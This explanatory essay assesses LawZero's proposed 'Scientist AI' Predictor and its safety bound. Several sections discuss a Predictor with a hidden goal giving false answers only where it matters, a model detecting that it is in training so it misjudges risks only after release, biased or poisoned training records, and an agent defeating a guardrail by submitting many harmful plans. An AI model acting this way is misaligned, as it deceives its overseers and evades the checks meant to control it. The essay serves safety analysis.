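LawZero's press statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a mathematical argument that the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The mathematics gives the product, but the claim that it is extremely small depends on the two middle rows of the table, and nobody can compute either factor in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose that testers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar penalties. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but the search could not confirm such a claim.

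### Goals that arise by accident

Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training can produce a network with an internal goal that nobody rewarded. Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any persistent goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A Predictor with such a goal could answer nearly every question honestly and give false answers only to the few that matter for achieving it.

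Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't depend on where the errors come from. A hidden goal still has to show up as a pattern of wrong safety judgements, and such patterns are rare and training doesn't reward them. Bengio and colleagues also require at least a fixed share of training questions to be about harms, so that such misjudgements affect the penalty. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

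The reply is weakest against the strongest form of the objection, in which the network has an internal goal, because a single goal could coordinate all the errors. The risk depends on how often training produces networks with such a goal, which cannot be determined by counting the errors they would have to make. Consequence invariance does remove one known cause of such goals, which is rewarding a network for results in the world.

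### Knowledge that the model cannot put into words

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's latent-knowledge problem threatens any safety argument based on honest answers. Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility theorem also covers Scientist AI. The theorem assumes that training can't separate an honest model from one that predicts its evaluator.

The Predictor is meant to output the posterior rather than anyone's opinion, and Requirement 3.34 allows only one set of answers to have zero penalty. A penalty that met this requirement would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Bengio and colleagues give no formula for one. For facts that nobody observes, a practical penalty can check only whether the answers fit the record and are consistent with each other. A predictor that treated "true" as "what a well-informed person would say" might pass both checks. Bengio and colleagues expect this confusion to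 make it less accurate elsewhere, because "true" also has to fit measurements and proofs.

Their other reply relies on the Explainer, which has to state in ordinary language which facts an answer depends on. The Predictor assigns each fact a probability, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion incurs a penalty. They concede that internal representations the model can't put into words could still affect its answers, so they call the problem partly mitigated.

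### A biased starting point or record

The bound compares trained Predictors with random ones, so a bad starting distribution would weaken it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. A network that initially answers about 50% to every question also errs on the safe side, because a misjudgement is dangerous only when the estimate of harm is low.

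A biased prior or record is more serious, because it changes the reference. Suppose the record left out every case in which a published warning caused a panic. Under the posterior, such warnings would appear harmless, and even a perfect Predictor would reproduce the error, as the Hubble mirror reproduced the error in its template. The safety bound would not reveal the error either, because it is calculated from the same posterior.

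Contextualisation helps against false claims in the data, because a planted lie enters only as something a source said. It doesn't help if someone selects which true records to include, or attacks the rewriting program. Bengio and colleagues think it would be hard to choose data that steers the Predictor towards a particular harm, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they say their argument doesn't cover deliberate attacks of this kind. They also note that the symmetry is relative to the prior, so it can't reveal a bias in the prior itself.

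### The next training run

The record stays fixed during one training run, but developers will want to update it. Bengio and colleagues allow the next run's record to include events that the previous Predictor's answers helped cause. The Predictor can therefore influence its reference over several runs.

They reply that no single run rewards this. An answer that distorts next year's record gets no reward this year, and next year's model is trained to explain the distortion along with the rest of the record. This removes the incentive to distort the record, but answers can still distort it, just as an oracle's honest forecast can still cause a bank run. Repeated runs resemble the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, in which the final forecast can depend on the first one.

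The effect is easier to correct if each record includes the answer that people had received. Suppose the first Predictor announced a high risk and a run followed. If the announcement is on record, the next Predictor can account for the possibility that the warning caused the run, rather than overestimating how weak the bank was.

Competition between developers could also favour Predictors whose answers made events more predictable, even if every developer followed Requirement 3.36.

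### Predictions that people can use

A forecast that assumes nobody will read it can mislead a company that acts on it. The Predictor avoids this by forecasting the effects of each possible answer, provided it has learned how people react. The guardrail uses refusing to answer as the safe default, but Bengio and colleagues say that situations where refusing is itself risky, which would include many medical emergencies, need a separate analysis.

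Another objection is that useful systems have to be active. Scientists run experiments when two theories explain the data equally well, but the Predictor just averages over both, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold search databases, run code or call other tools under written rules, and would judge a tool by how much it improves the predictions. They don't show that such a system would keep up with AI agents trained on results.

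Restricting what users can ask would narrow its uses further. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, since someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This would also block many questions in business and politics, because they are about how people will behave.

### Agents with a Predictor as guardrail

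LawZero wants to use the Predictor to check other companies' AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a software patch. Before the agent can install it, the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness.

Bengio and colleagues say that their argument for the Predictor's safety doesn't extend to this combination. It leaves out adversarial questions, agents built around the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact. The bound concerns errors that arise by accident in training, but an agent can search for errors. Suppose a guardrail passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and that chance could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal.

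*AI Safety* therefore treats the Predictor as one layer among several and recommends adding different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of it. Limiting how many plans an agent may submit would also help. The Predictor must not be trained on the consequences of the agent's actions, because a guardrail trained on how well the agent's projects turn out would have an incentive to influence the results.

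### What LawZero has built and tested

The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. It states what the contextualising program, the training penalty and the guardrail must achieve, and proposes ways to test the assumptions. Testers could rephrase and translate a question, or ask it both in factual form and as a report of what somebody said, and look for answers that change when they shouldn't. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data and compare its safety and reasoning with the original's.

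A published study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, summarised on LawZero's *Research* page, bears indirectly on the design. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out some of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and some could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise afterwards, so a model that can distinguish them might be able to detect that it is in training. If a Predictor with a hidden goal could do the same, it might misjudge risks only after release, when no penalty applied.

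On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany. It had started with $40 million from philanthropists. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on November 10, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.
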